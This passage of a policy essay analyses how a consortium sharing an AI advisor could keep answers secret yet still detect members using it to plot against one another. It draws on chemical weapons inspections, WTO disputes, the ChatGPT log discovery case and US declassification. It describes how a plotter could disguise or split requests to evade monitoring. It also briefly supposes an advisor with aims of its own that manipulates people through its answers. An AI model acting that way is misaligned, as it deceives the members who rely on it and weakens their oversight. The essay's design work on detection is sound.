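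An immediate public notice could prompt the buyer to look more closely, but if a notice alone justified a complaint, every routine purchase would lead to a complaint.

### Chemical weapons inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a carefully designed procedure for disclosing secrets after a complaint. The treaty had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows any member to request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the same site, gives the detailed timetable.

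1. The requesting state describes the site, the rule it suspects the other state of breaking, and its evidence.
2. The Executive Council, a committee of member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Three-quarters of all its members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither of the two states involved may vote.
3. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. None of them may be a national of either state.
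4. The inspected state must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides may spend much of that time negotiating over the site's boundary, while the inspectors monitor vehicles leaving it.
5. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more.
6. The final report goes to every member.

A consortium would do well to copy the rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. If a ten-member consortium required three-quarters of all members to block a complaint, and excluded both parties from the vote, all eight of the others would have to object, so any one of them could keep the complaint alive. If votes were weighted by investment, as in Forethought's plan, the other members could never block a complaint against the United States, because together they would have only 48 per cent of the votes.

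Rules on "managed access" protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical tests to checking whether particular substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is harmless, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

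Inspectors may not keep irrelevant material. The inspected state sees a draft of the report and can ask the inspectors to remove unrelated secrets, but the treaty organisation's staff make the final decision. The staff also keep the detailed evidence in a protected appendix, so the other members receive only the general findings.

A limit like the one on chemical tests would be especially useful for a shared advisor. Staff could search the accused member's records for questions about graphite refining and look no further if there were none. Records are also easier to secure than buildings, because nobody can remove a sealed record while the two sides argue about the inspection boundary. But the state requesting a chemical inspection has to know which site it suspects, whereas a graphite buyer could not identify a particular log entry. The consortium would therefore have to accept a complaint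 that named only a member, a subject and a rough period.

### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. No member had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

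One explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations. A government that knows inspectors could arrive anywhere at 12 hours' notice has good reason not to build a secret plant, and without secret plants other members have no need to complain. By 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Many of them, though, probably never wanted chemical weapons.

The other explanation is that making a formal accusation is too politically damaging. Syria is strong evidence for this. It joined in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, and inspectors were thought to have seen it eliminated by 2016. In August 2025, after the Assad government had fallen, its former chemical weapons experts told inspectors about undeclared items, and the OPCW (2026) said some of these might count as chemical weapons. In Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a UN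 official tells the Council that more than a hundred other sites may have been involved in the old programme. The threat of a challenge inspection clearly did not make Syria declare everything.

The United States and its allies suspected Syria strongly enough to bomb it in April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in Douma, without ever using the complaint procedure, known as a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

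Governments had alternatives to the challenge procedure, which partly explains its disuse. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Malaysia, Germany and the United Kingdom without anyone invoking it. A government might also fear that an inspection would find nothing and seem to clear the violator. And it faces Carnegie and Carson's disclosure dilemma, because its evidence could reveal how its spies work.

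The high political threshold seems the better explanation for Syria, while for most other members the record fits either explanation. A consortium should consider both whether members will find grounds to complain and whether they will then do so. If the target of request C had a 10 per cent chance each month of finding good grounds but complained only one time in five, c would be 2 per cent and the penalty would have to exceed 102.

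The treaty also lets only governments start an investigation, and the OPCW (2025) told its members that its own staff cannot. A consortium could let its independent reader lodge complaints, so that a small member would not have to accuse its largest customer. It could also offer a milder first step like the treaty's, which lets a state ask another to clarify a doubtful situation and requires an answer within ten days. That could give an honest graphite buyer time to produce an ordinary purchasing plan, but also a plotter time to finish buying the refineries.

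### Secret business figures in trade disputes

Governments complain much more readily at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where they have brought more than 600 disputes since 1995. Lost sales are easier to see than a hidden laboratory, and trade complaints are fairly routine between friendly countries. The procedure is also hard to block. If consultations fail, the complainant gets a panel of adjudicators unless every member, including the complainant, agrees not to have one.

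In October 2004 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization about European support for Airbus, and the European side complained about American support for Boeing. The panels needed figures that each company badly wanted to keep from the other. They created a category called highly sensitive business information, which approved officials and outside advisers could read only in secure rooms, on computers with no network connection. Neither company's employees could be approved to read the other's files. The published rulings replace confidential figures with asterisks.

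A similar rule would let a battery maker's outside lawyers examine a competitor's record without passing it to the company's own chemists. The rule would be less reassuring when the complainant is a state, because its lawyers and its intelligence service work for the same government.

The aircraft cases are a poor model for deterrence. The United States did not get permission to retaliate over Airbus until October 2019, 15 years after it complained. At the model's monthly discount factor of 0.98, a penalty 15 years away is worth less than 3 per cent of an immediate one. WTO remedies are also usually not retroactive, so a government that ends an illegal subsidy after losing normally keeps what it has already gained, which is close to the free bet that worried Iklé.

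The WTO has a more useful answer to parties that refuse to hand over evidence. In *Canada–Aircraft*, Brazil's case over aircraft subsidies, Canada would not give the panel details of the financing for one airline's purchases. Brazil asked the panel to draw an adverse inference, which meant concluding that the missing details would have hurt Canada's case, but the panel declined. In August 1999 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals, held that governments must answer a panel's requests for information, and that a panel may draw adverse inferences if they refuse. It added that it might well have drawn the inference itself on these facts, but it did not find that the panel had erred in law, and it left the result unchanged.

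An adverse inference from a refusal to cooperate is fair only if innocent parties would usually cooperate, so good protection for secrets makes a refusal much stronger evidence of guilt. Suppose a complaint has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and 95 per cent of guilty members refuse to cooperate. If 80 per cent of innocent members also refuse because they fear leaks, a refusal raises the chance of guilt only to about 34 per cent. If a secure reading room means that only 10 per cent of innocent members refuse, a refusal raises the chance of guilt to about 80 per cent.

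The panel's caution suggests that a consortium should decide in advance what happens after a refusal. For example, if the asker refused to let a neutral reader examine its purchasing files, the target could automatically receive the disputed question.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

An American court has had to decide when a dispute justifies disclosing ChatGPT's records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers later joined it. They allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. To test this, they wanted to see its answers to users, who are not parties to the case.

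The logs had to be preserved before they could be disclosed. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes, ordered OpenAI to keep logs that it would otherwise have deleted (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, 2025). OpenAI had argued that the order was disproportionate and conflicted with its retention policies (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*). Sidney Stein, the district judge overseeing the case, declined to overrule her. The general duty to keep new logs ended that autumn.

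The publishers proposed examining a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, but eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then spent about two and a half months processing the sample and removing details that could identify users. It wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' articles, but the publishers asked for the whole sample.

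In *Order*, issued on 7 November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She found that OpenAI had not explained why users needed protection beyond removing identifying details and a protective order, which restricts how the parties may use evidence. She also cited a music publishers' case against Anthropic, in which another judge had ordered the company to produce a complete sample of five million records.

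OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were irrelevant. The publishers themselves had estimated that 0.001 to 0.006 per cent might be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations. Even at the higher estimate, OpenAI would hand over more than 16,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. Many would be about users' relationships, immigration status or finances. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) argued that Anthropic had volunteered its records, and that those were single questions and replies. A whole conversation usually reveals more about the user.

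Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI loses privacy gambit* (2026), he pointed to three safeguards and noted that users had voluntarily submitted their conversations to OpenAI. Mealey's *OpenAI Can’t Escape Production Of 20M Chat Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that he found Wang had not ignored less burdensome options. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his conclusion that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". This test is lenient, so he may not have thought full production was the best solution.

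In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes her telling the parties to agree on a way to remove identifying details from these logs too.

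In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, claiming that it had deleted conversations and had concealed for two years that it could search for their content (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was protecting users' privacy (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*). In August it was still opposing sanctions that could stop it from relying on the 20 million conversations in its defence (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). By September Stein was considering requests to decide the case without a trial.

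A consortium could avoid much of this trouble by having its own staff hold the records, run the search and release only the relevant records. In OpenAI's case, the accused party held the records and would have run the search, so the publishers had little reason to trust its selection. The consortium's staff would need to store the records in a searchable form from the start. OpenAI said it kept old conversations compressed and could not search their text without unpacking them first.

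The publishers also had a better reason to want irrelevant conversations than the target of request C would. They needed a representative sample so that experts could measure how often ChatGPT used their articles or wrongly attributed false statements to them. The graphite buyer needs only the entries about its graphite.

Removing names protects ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users much better than it would protect a group of ten members. Members whose records might be opened in someone else's dispute should also have a chance to object, which ChatGPT's users did not really have.

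The case also shows that disclosure through a dispute can be slow and expensive. The publishers asked for the logs in May 2024, and Stein upheld the order 20 months later. In the simple model, exposure after 20 months would not deter request C even if it were certain. The New York Times had spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies in court, according to the Los Angeles Times. A small member could not afford that, so the consortium would need to pay for investigating complaints.

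### When waiting for a complaint is efficient

Economists have studied how to check a claim when checking is expensive. In a 1979 model by Robert Townsend, a lender can learn how well a borrower's business has done only by paying for an inspection. If the lender can't inspect at random, the best contract looks much like an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed amount, and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay. A borrower who pays in full owes the same amount however well the business has done, so the lender has no reason to inspect.

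This works because a dishonest borrower has to make the claim that triggers the inspection. The sender of request C doesn't have to claim anything unusual, and the complaint has to come from a target that may know nothing about the request. The nearest equivalent to the borrower's claim is a request for special treatment. For example, an asker might want extra secrecy because it says it owns the grid it is asking about. The consortium could check every such claim, as long as members didn't make one with nearly every question.

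Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random checks can do better than always checking a particular kind of report. The simple model shows why, if q now stands for the share of reports checked. When a liar stands to gain 10 units or lose 40, q only has to be above 10/(10 + 40), or one in five, to deter lying, so checking every report would waste most of the effort. Random checks save a lot only when the penalty is large compared with the gain. Request C still needs 71 per cent, because its gain is much larger than the penalty.

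Complaints can help the staff find harmful answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and members complain about 30 per cent of harmful answers and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the staff open only disputed records, they read about 33 harmless answers for every harmful one they find, compared with 999 if they open records at random.

Complaints are therefore 30 times as efficient in this example, but they still miss 70 per cent of the harmful answers. To raise the chance of a response above 71 per cent, auditors would also have to read about 59 per cent of the undisputed answers, even if they caught every harmful one they read. If the penalty were 150 instead of 40, they would need to read about 14 per cent.

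Waiting for a complaint makes most sense when the harm soon becomes visible and the consortium can still put it right. If a member copied another's battery, the copy would go on sale and the original inventor could claim compensation. Someone buying refineries through intermediaries could stay hidden for much longer, and the target might lose its supply before the buyer was discovered.

### Complaints made to learn secrets

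A competitor could accuse the sender of request A of plotting just to get a look at the sender's battery chemistry. Lawyers call this kind of baseless search a fishing expedition. To prevent it, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to refrain from unfounded inspection requests. After an inspection, the Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request one and, if so, considers making it pay some of the costs. No state has requested such an inspection, so we don't know whether these rules would work.

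The best protection is probably for an independent reader to open the record first. Suppose the battery secret is worth 20 units to the competitor, and the reader would wrongly release it 5 per cent of the time. A baseless complaint would then gain the competitor 1 unit on average. If the competitor had to pay a 2-unit deposit and lost it when the complaint failed, it would do better not to complain.

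If complainants could read the record themselves, the competitor would always get its 20 units, and only a deposit above 21 would deter it. A deposit that high would also deter many honest members. A target with a 30 per cent chance of being right and 50 units to gain from a successful complaint would risk no more than about 21. So who reads the record first matters much more than the size of the deposit.

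An honest member's complaint will often fail, because members can rarely be certain of what they suspect. The consortium should return the deposit if the complainant had reasonable evidence but was wrong. It could also compensate the member whose record the reader opened. In Mookherjee and Png's model, it is also worthwhile to reward people whom an inspector has checked and found honest.

A failed complaint can still reveal what a member is working on. If the staff reported that a member had asked nothing about lithium, a competitor could complain about sodium next, then vanadium, and gradually work out which battery that member was developing. The staff should therefore give the same reply, "no violation found", whether the member had asked no relevant questions or only harmless ones. A limit on complaints about the same member would also help, although the target of a real plot might need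 to complain more than once as new evidence appeared.

The staff already hold the record, so the independent reader can open it without alerting the asker. The reader should hear the asker's explanation before releasing anything that might be innocent. If the record shows an obvious plot, however, the reader should warn the target before hearing from the asker, as with compartments.

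## Who decides how secret an answer is

Every hybrid rule depends on someone deciding how secret each answer should be. This decision comes before anyone can complain about the secrecy, and it assigns the answer a tier, which is the level of secrecy that determines who sees it and when. A plotter will try to get request C into the tier meant for request B.

The asker, the consortium's staff, a panel of members or the advisor itself could set an answer's secrecy tier. A member can easily disguise a question about attacking a rival as one about protecting itself. For example, it could say it is worried about its own graphite supply, attach a list of refineries, contracts and stocks that really describes the rival's, and ask how an enemy could secretly take control of that supply. It could add that no other member should see the answer because it would help an attacker.

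### When the asker chooses

An asker that sets its own tier will choose the most secret one, and the plot will stay hidden. Yet the chemical weapons inspectorate lets its members choose, and its system works better than this suggests. Under the confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017), a state that supplies confidential information gives it one of three levels:

- **Restricted**, if unauthorised disclosure would harm the interests of a state or firm, or the treaty's effectiveness
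- **Protected**, if it could do substantial damage, as with unpublished details of a production process
- **Highly Protected**, if it would do serious damage, as with plant diagrams or a detailed customer list.

When deciding how secret information should be, states are supposed to consider the damage disclosure could do and the advantage it could give someone else. If a state doesn't choose a secrecy level, the organisation's Director-General sets a provisional one and consults the state.

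A confidentiality level determines how carefully people must handle information, but not who receives it. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty, lists what every member routinely receives, including the other members' initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the treaty requires members to receive. Every other member receives a state's declaration even if the state marks it Highly Protected. States may not use confidentiality to conceal a violation.

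A consortium could separate the two decisions in the same way. The asker would choose how securely the staff stored an answer, and the founding agreement would list what other members received regardless of that choice, such as the subject notice and any answer about their own assets. The graphite buyer would then receive the disguised request, whatever level of secrecy the asker claimed.

Somebody would still have to notice that the refineries supplied the buyer and not the asker. The treaty's drafters also had an easier job, because they knew in advance which declarations members would need, whereas nobody can list every kind of question members might ask a shared advisor.

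### Why officials keep too much secret

The consortium's staff could ask the sender of the disguised request to prove that the supply chain is its own. This would catch a careless plotter, but a careful one might buy a little graphite from the same refineries and show real contracts. The staff would then have to guess whether the request was legitimate.

Officials who have to guess whether an answer concerns a plot or an honest member's weak points have good reason to choose secrecy. Suppose an official receives 50 units of blame for publishing an honest member's weak points, and the same for hiding a plot that later comes to light. If only one hidden plot in ten ever comes to light, the expected blame for hiding one is 5 units, so the official will disclose an answer only if it is more than 91 per cent likely to concern a plot. If auditors checked enough secret answers to uncover half of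 the hidden plots, the threshold would fall to about 67 per cent.

The best-known figures on excessive secrecy come from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which President Clinton created in 1995. It hears appeals from people who asked an American agency to declassify a document and were refused or got no reply. The figures up to 2019 are from the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), and the 2024 figures are from the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

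| Period | Documents | Declassified in full | Declassified in part | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

ISCAP released at least part of three-quarters of the documents it reviewed up to 2019. That share can't be generalised to all American secrets, because people appeal over documents they badly want and think they can get. A core group of researchers and historians filed most of the appeals under review, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History*. The three people who received the most decisions between 2015 and 2019 won at least partial release of 363 out of 412 documents, or 88 per cent.

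ISCAP also gives priority to the oldest appeals, and may favour first-time appellants and issues it hasn't ruled on before. Many of the documents are decades old, so an agency may have classified them correctly but kept them classified too long. A partial release can be as little as one paragraph.

Selection of this kind can make a small problem look large. Suppose agencies wrongly withheld 10 per cent of the documents people asked for, and people appealed against 30 per cent of the wrong decisions but only 1 per cent of the right ones. About 77 per cent of appeals would then deserve to succeed. The true error rate could be much higher than 10 per cent or somewhat lower, and we can't work it out from the appeals. They are better evidence that other officials who look at the same document often reach a different conclusion.

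Part of the trouble may be the instructions that officials work from. In fiscal year 2024 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the American classification system, examined nine of the guides that tell staff what to classify and found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much of the decision to the person using the guide. The sample was small, with guides from only three agencies, and some of the faults were as minor as a missing signature.

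### A panel of members

ISCAP is also the closest thing to a panel of members. Its seats belong to the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. Several of these produce many secrets, yet they often vote to release one another's secrets.

Majority voting probably helps to get answers opened. If each of five panellists has a 70 per cent chance of voting to open an answer, independently of the others, a majority will do so about 84 per cent of the time, but all five will do so only 17 per cent of the time. Lifting a wartime patent secrecy order required unanimity.

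The comparison with ISCAP fails because its members all work for the same president, and an agency head can appeal to the president against a decision. They have little reason to fear that a colleague will attack their power grid. A consortium's panellists would have to read an answer before setting its tier, so the sender of a genuine request B would have exposed its weak points to several rivals before the panel voted. The panel would handle the disguised request C well if the graphite buyer were on the panel, because its representative would recognise the refineries. Without the buyer, the other panellists might see only a sensible study of supply risks.

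Panels are also slow. In fiscal year 2024, ISCAP decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones. That reduced its backlog by 24, to about 1,200, which would take roughly 50 years to clear at the same rate. One of the 14 appeals, numbered 2014-030, concerned papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961. Agencies had withheld them in full, and ISCAP released every page. In the simple model, disclosure has to come within about 11 months to deter request C, so a panel with a similar backlog could not be the main safeguard.

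A panel could have more influence by setting rules that apply to later cases. ISCAP's record on this is mixed. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praised ISCAP's fairness but said its example had not appreciably changed some agencies' practices. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (August 2026) told agencies that ISCAP's decisions set precedents and that agencies must update their guides to match. ISCAP can also send unanswered cases back to an agency, which then has another year to make a first decision or 180 days to decide an internal appeal. It is too early to know whether agencies will comply.

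With precedents, a consortium could decide one supply-chain question carefully and apply that decision to hundreds of similar ones. But if it published its precedents in detail, plotters could learn how to word a request so that the answer falls in the most secret tier.

### Letting the advisor sort its own answers

The advisor could assign a tier in seconds without showing the answer to anyone else. It might also be the best at spotting the disguise, because it could check the attached list against its information on the graphite industry and find that most of the refineries sell to somebody else.

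The obvious objection is that the members would have to trust the same judgement that may have gone wrong. If the advisor has answered request C instead of refusing, it has probably mistaken the plot for an honest question, and it will make the same mistake when it sets the tier. If it refuses 95 plots in every 100, it will answer the other five and keep them secret. A second copy of the same advisor would probably miss all five. A system with a different design that recognised 60 per cent of those five would catch three.

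The objection is stronger if the advisor has aims of its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke argued that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate people through their answers, and an oracle that also chose who read each answer would have another way to manipulate them. A member with a large role in training the advisor might also teach it to grant that member's requests for secrecy more readily.

Some evidence suggests that AI can handle the volume. The US State Department has too many old diplomatic cables for people to review, so in 2022 it began a trial of AI-assisted declassification. By June 2024 the process had covered 450,000 cables, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. This is a much easier test than a shared advisor would face, because the AI was sorting documents written years earlier by diplomats who weren't trying to evade it.

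It seems reasonable for the advisor to propose a tier, but not to make the final decision. A separately built system could check every proposal without seeing the asker's explanation, because askers who disguise a request do so mostly there. Staff could decide the cases where the two systems disagreed, and a panel could hear appeals using an edited version of the answer.

### Charging for secrecy

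A consortium could avoid some of these judgments by charging members to keep an answer secret. The US Department of Energy does this at its user facilities, which are large machines, such as X-ray sources and supercomputers, that outside researchers can apply to use. Users pay no fee if they intend to publish their results, and the full cost if the work is proprietary (Office of Science, *Frequently Asked Questions*). The department had 31 of these facilities in 2012 and expected about 26,500 researchers to use them in fiscal year 2013 (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Department of Energy User Facilities*, 2012).

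Brookhaven National Laboratory's *NSLS-II Proprietary Research Policy and Procedure* lets users of one X-ray source keep their data confidential and own their inventions if they pay in advance, at $790 an hour for fiscal year 2026. A 24-hour experiment, with the usual two hours for setting up and taking down, would cost about $20,500.

Few users seem to choose this. Brookhaven describes the "vast majority" of its X-ray source's research as public, and Berkeley Lab says nearly all user projects at its Foundry are non-proprietary. There seems to be no published percentage for all the facilities together. The price can't be the only reason users choose openness, because many are presumably academics who would want to publish anyway.

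Charging for secrecy also leaves some decisions to judgment. Brookhaven's paying users have to describe their work without revealing proprietary details, and the facility's director decides whether to accept it. The Advanced Light Source's *Proprietary and Non-proprietary Beamtime* requires proprietary data to embody trade secrets that a user developed at private expense and that are not generally known. Paying users must still provide enough information for each experiment to be safe, according to Argonne's *Differences between non proprietary and proprietary*. A consortium could likewise charge to keep an answer secret but still announce its subject.

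A fee for secrecy would work quite well for request A. A member that would gain little from hiding its battery chemistry would publish it to save the fee. A member that expected a large profit would pay, and the payment would compensate the other nine for the delay.

A fee for secrecy would not stop request C, because the plotter values secrecy more than almost anyone. Suppose secrecy is worth 20 units to the battery maker, 60 to the grid operator and 100 to the plotter. The plotter's figure is the value of a permanent hidden advantage in the simple model. A fee of 25 would make the battery maker publish, but the grid operator and the plotter would both pay. If the fee rose above 60, the grid operator would publish too, but the plotter would keep paying until it passed 100. A fee that high would also stop nearly all honest members from keeping their answers secret.

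The fee would still make plots easier to find. If 80 of every 100 requests for secrecy were like the battery maker's, 19 were like the grid operator's and one was a plot, a fee of 25 would leave 20 secret answers to check instead of 100. The fees could also pay for the checking.

A flat fee would be unfair to poorer members. A large state could pay for secrecy out of habit, while a small one might have to choose between protecting its hospitals and its power grid. Scaling the fee to a member's income would be fairer, as would giving each member a few free secret answers a year that it could not sell, though a plotter might need only one free answer. The consortium should also avoid copying Brookhaven's practice of giving approved proprietary proposals priority for machine time, because its richest members could then buy faster access as well as secrecy.

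### Releasing a random share

A lottery needs even less judgment. The consortium could draw a fixed share of answers at random immediately after the advisor gives them, publish those, and keep the rest secret permanently. This would prevent askers from negotiating exemptions and officials from granting them to friends.

If the share is s, and readers respond effectively to 90 per cent of the harmful answers they see, the draw deters request C when

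0.9s > V/(V + S)

With V = 100 and an exposure cost of S = 40, as before, the right side is about 0.71, so the consortium would have to publish more than 79 per cent of all answers. With S = 400, the right side is 0.2, and the consortium would have to publish more than about 22 per cent.

The share has to be so high in the first case because a plotter that escapes the draw keeps the full 100 units, much more than it loses if caught, so it will plot even when it will probably be caught. If the penalty were four times the prize, even a one in four chance of exposure would make plotting not worth the risk. But 400 units is 200 months of the plotter's earnings, far more than members would probably impose on a major power.

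Honest askers enter the same draw. With the values used earlier, the sender of request B will go to a private AI system if its expected harm from other readers exceeds 10 units. If the consortium publishes 79 per cent of answers, the sender will stay only if publication would cause it less than about 13 units of harm. At 22 per cent, it could accept up to about 45 units. Publishing a list of the weakest points in a national grid could easily do more harm than that.

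A harsher penalty doesn't solve this, because honest members then lose more when they are misunderstood. If readers mistake one innocent answer in twenty for a plot, an honest member loses on average about 1.6 units per question under the 79 per cent draw with a penalty of 40, and about 4.4 under the 22 per cent draw with a penalty of 400.

Sending the randomly chosen answers to the independent reader would be much better than publishing them. Suppose publication would do 100 units of harm to the sender of request B, and the reader leaks 5 per cent of what it sees. If 22 per cent of answers are chosen, the sender's expected harm falls from about 22 units to about 1. The draw deters the plotter just as well, provided the reader is as good as the members at recognising plots and can warn the target. Random publication makes sense mainly if the members can't agree on a reader they all trust.

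### Splitting a question into harmless parts

A plotter can also avoid the most closely watched tiers by splitting request C into ordinary questions, like the fourteen about graphite refiners.

The countermeasure is to set the tier for the whole series. The OPCW has a limited version of this rule, which requires staff writing a new confidential document to consider the sensitivity of related information they already hold. A consortium's system could assess each new question together with everything the same member had asked over the past year, and raise the tier or alert the independent reader when the combination looked worse than any single question.

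A simple calculation shows how much this can help. If one in 1,000 of the members' research projects is a plot, and each of the fourteen questions is twice as likely to come from a plotter as from an honest buyer, a single question raises the chance of a plot to only about 0.2 per cent. All fourteen raise it to about 94 per cent if each is independent evidence. They usually wouldn't be independent, because a purchasing department that asks about one refiner's debts will probably ask about the others' debts too. If the fourteen questions were worth only five independent ones, the chance would be about 3 per cent, which would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

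A plotter could spread its questions over several years, split them with an ally or ask half of them elsewhere. Comparing different members' questions would help detect allies working together, but only a machine should do it, since any person who compared them would learn what every member was working on.

The consortium should also make one random draw for each series, rather than one for each question. If it drew 22 per cent of individual questions and opened the whole series whenever it picked one, a member with fourteen linked questions would have a 97 per cent chance of exposure. This would catch plotters, but it would also ruin honest members with long projects.

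### Repeated extensions

An asker that gets a secret tier for a year may request another year each time the period ends. OPCW members seldom need to request extensions, because their information stays classified indefinitely unless they specify a period, and nobody can declassify it without their written consent. These rules are reasonable for a factory's plans, but a consortium that copied them would let the sender of request C hide its plan forever.

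American agencies must repeatedly justify long secrecy to someone outside the agency. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) must approve exemptions from automatic declassification at 25, 50 and 75 years. It asks what damage disclosure would do and whether the agency has identified specific information, so an agency can't exempt everything it finds awkward. The National Archives describes the standard for the longest exemptions as very high. These periods are far too long for a shared advisor, but the consortium could also make each extension harder to get than the last.

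The simple model suggests that this would give honest members more time without losing deterrence. A six-month embargo does not deter when every extension is more likely than not, but it still narrowly deters if the asker has a 70 per cent chance of a first extension, a 20 per cent chance of a second and no chance of a third. A grid operator with a real repair schedule would usually get its first extra six months.

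Some grid repairs take years, however, and some weaknesses, such as a country's dependence on a single dam, can't be repaired. When the last extension ran out, the consortium could withhold only the dangerous passage of an answer about such a weakness and publish the rest. The independent reader could then check each year that the passage still described only the asker's own dam.
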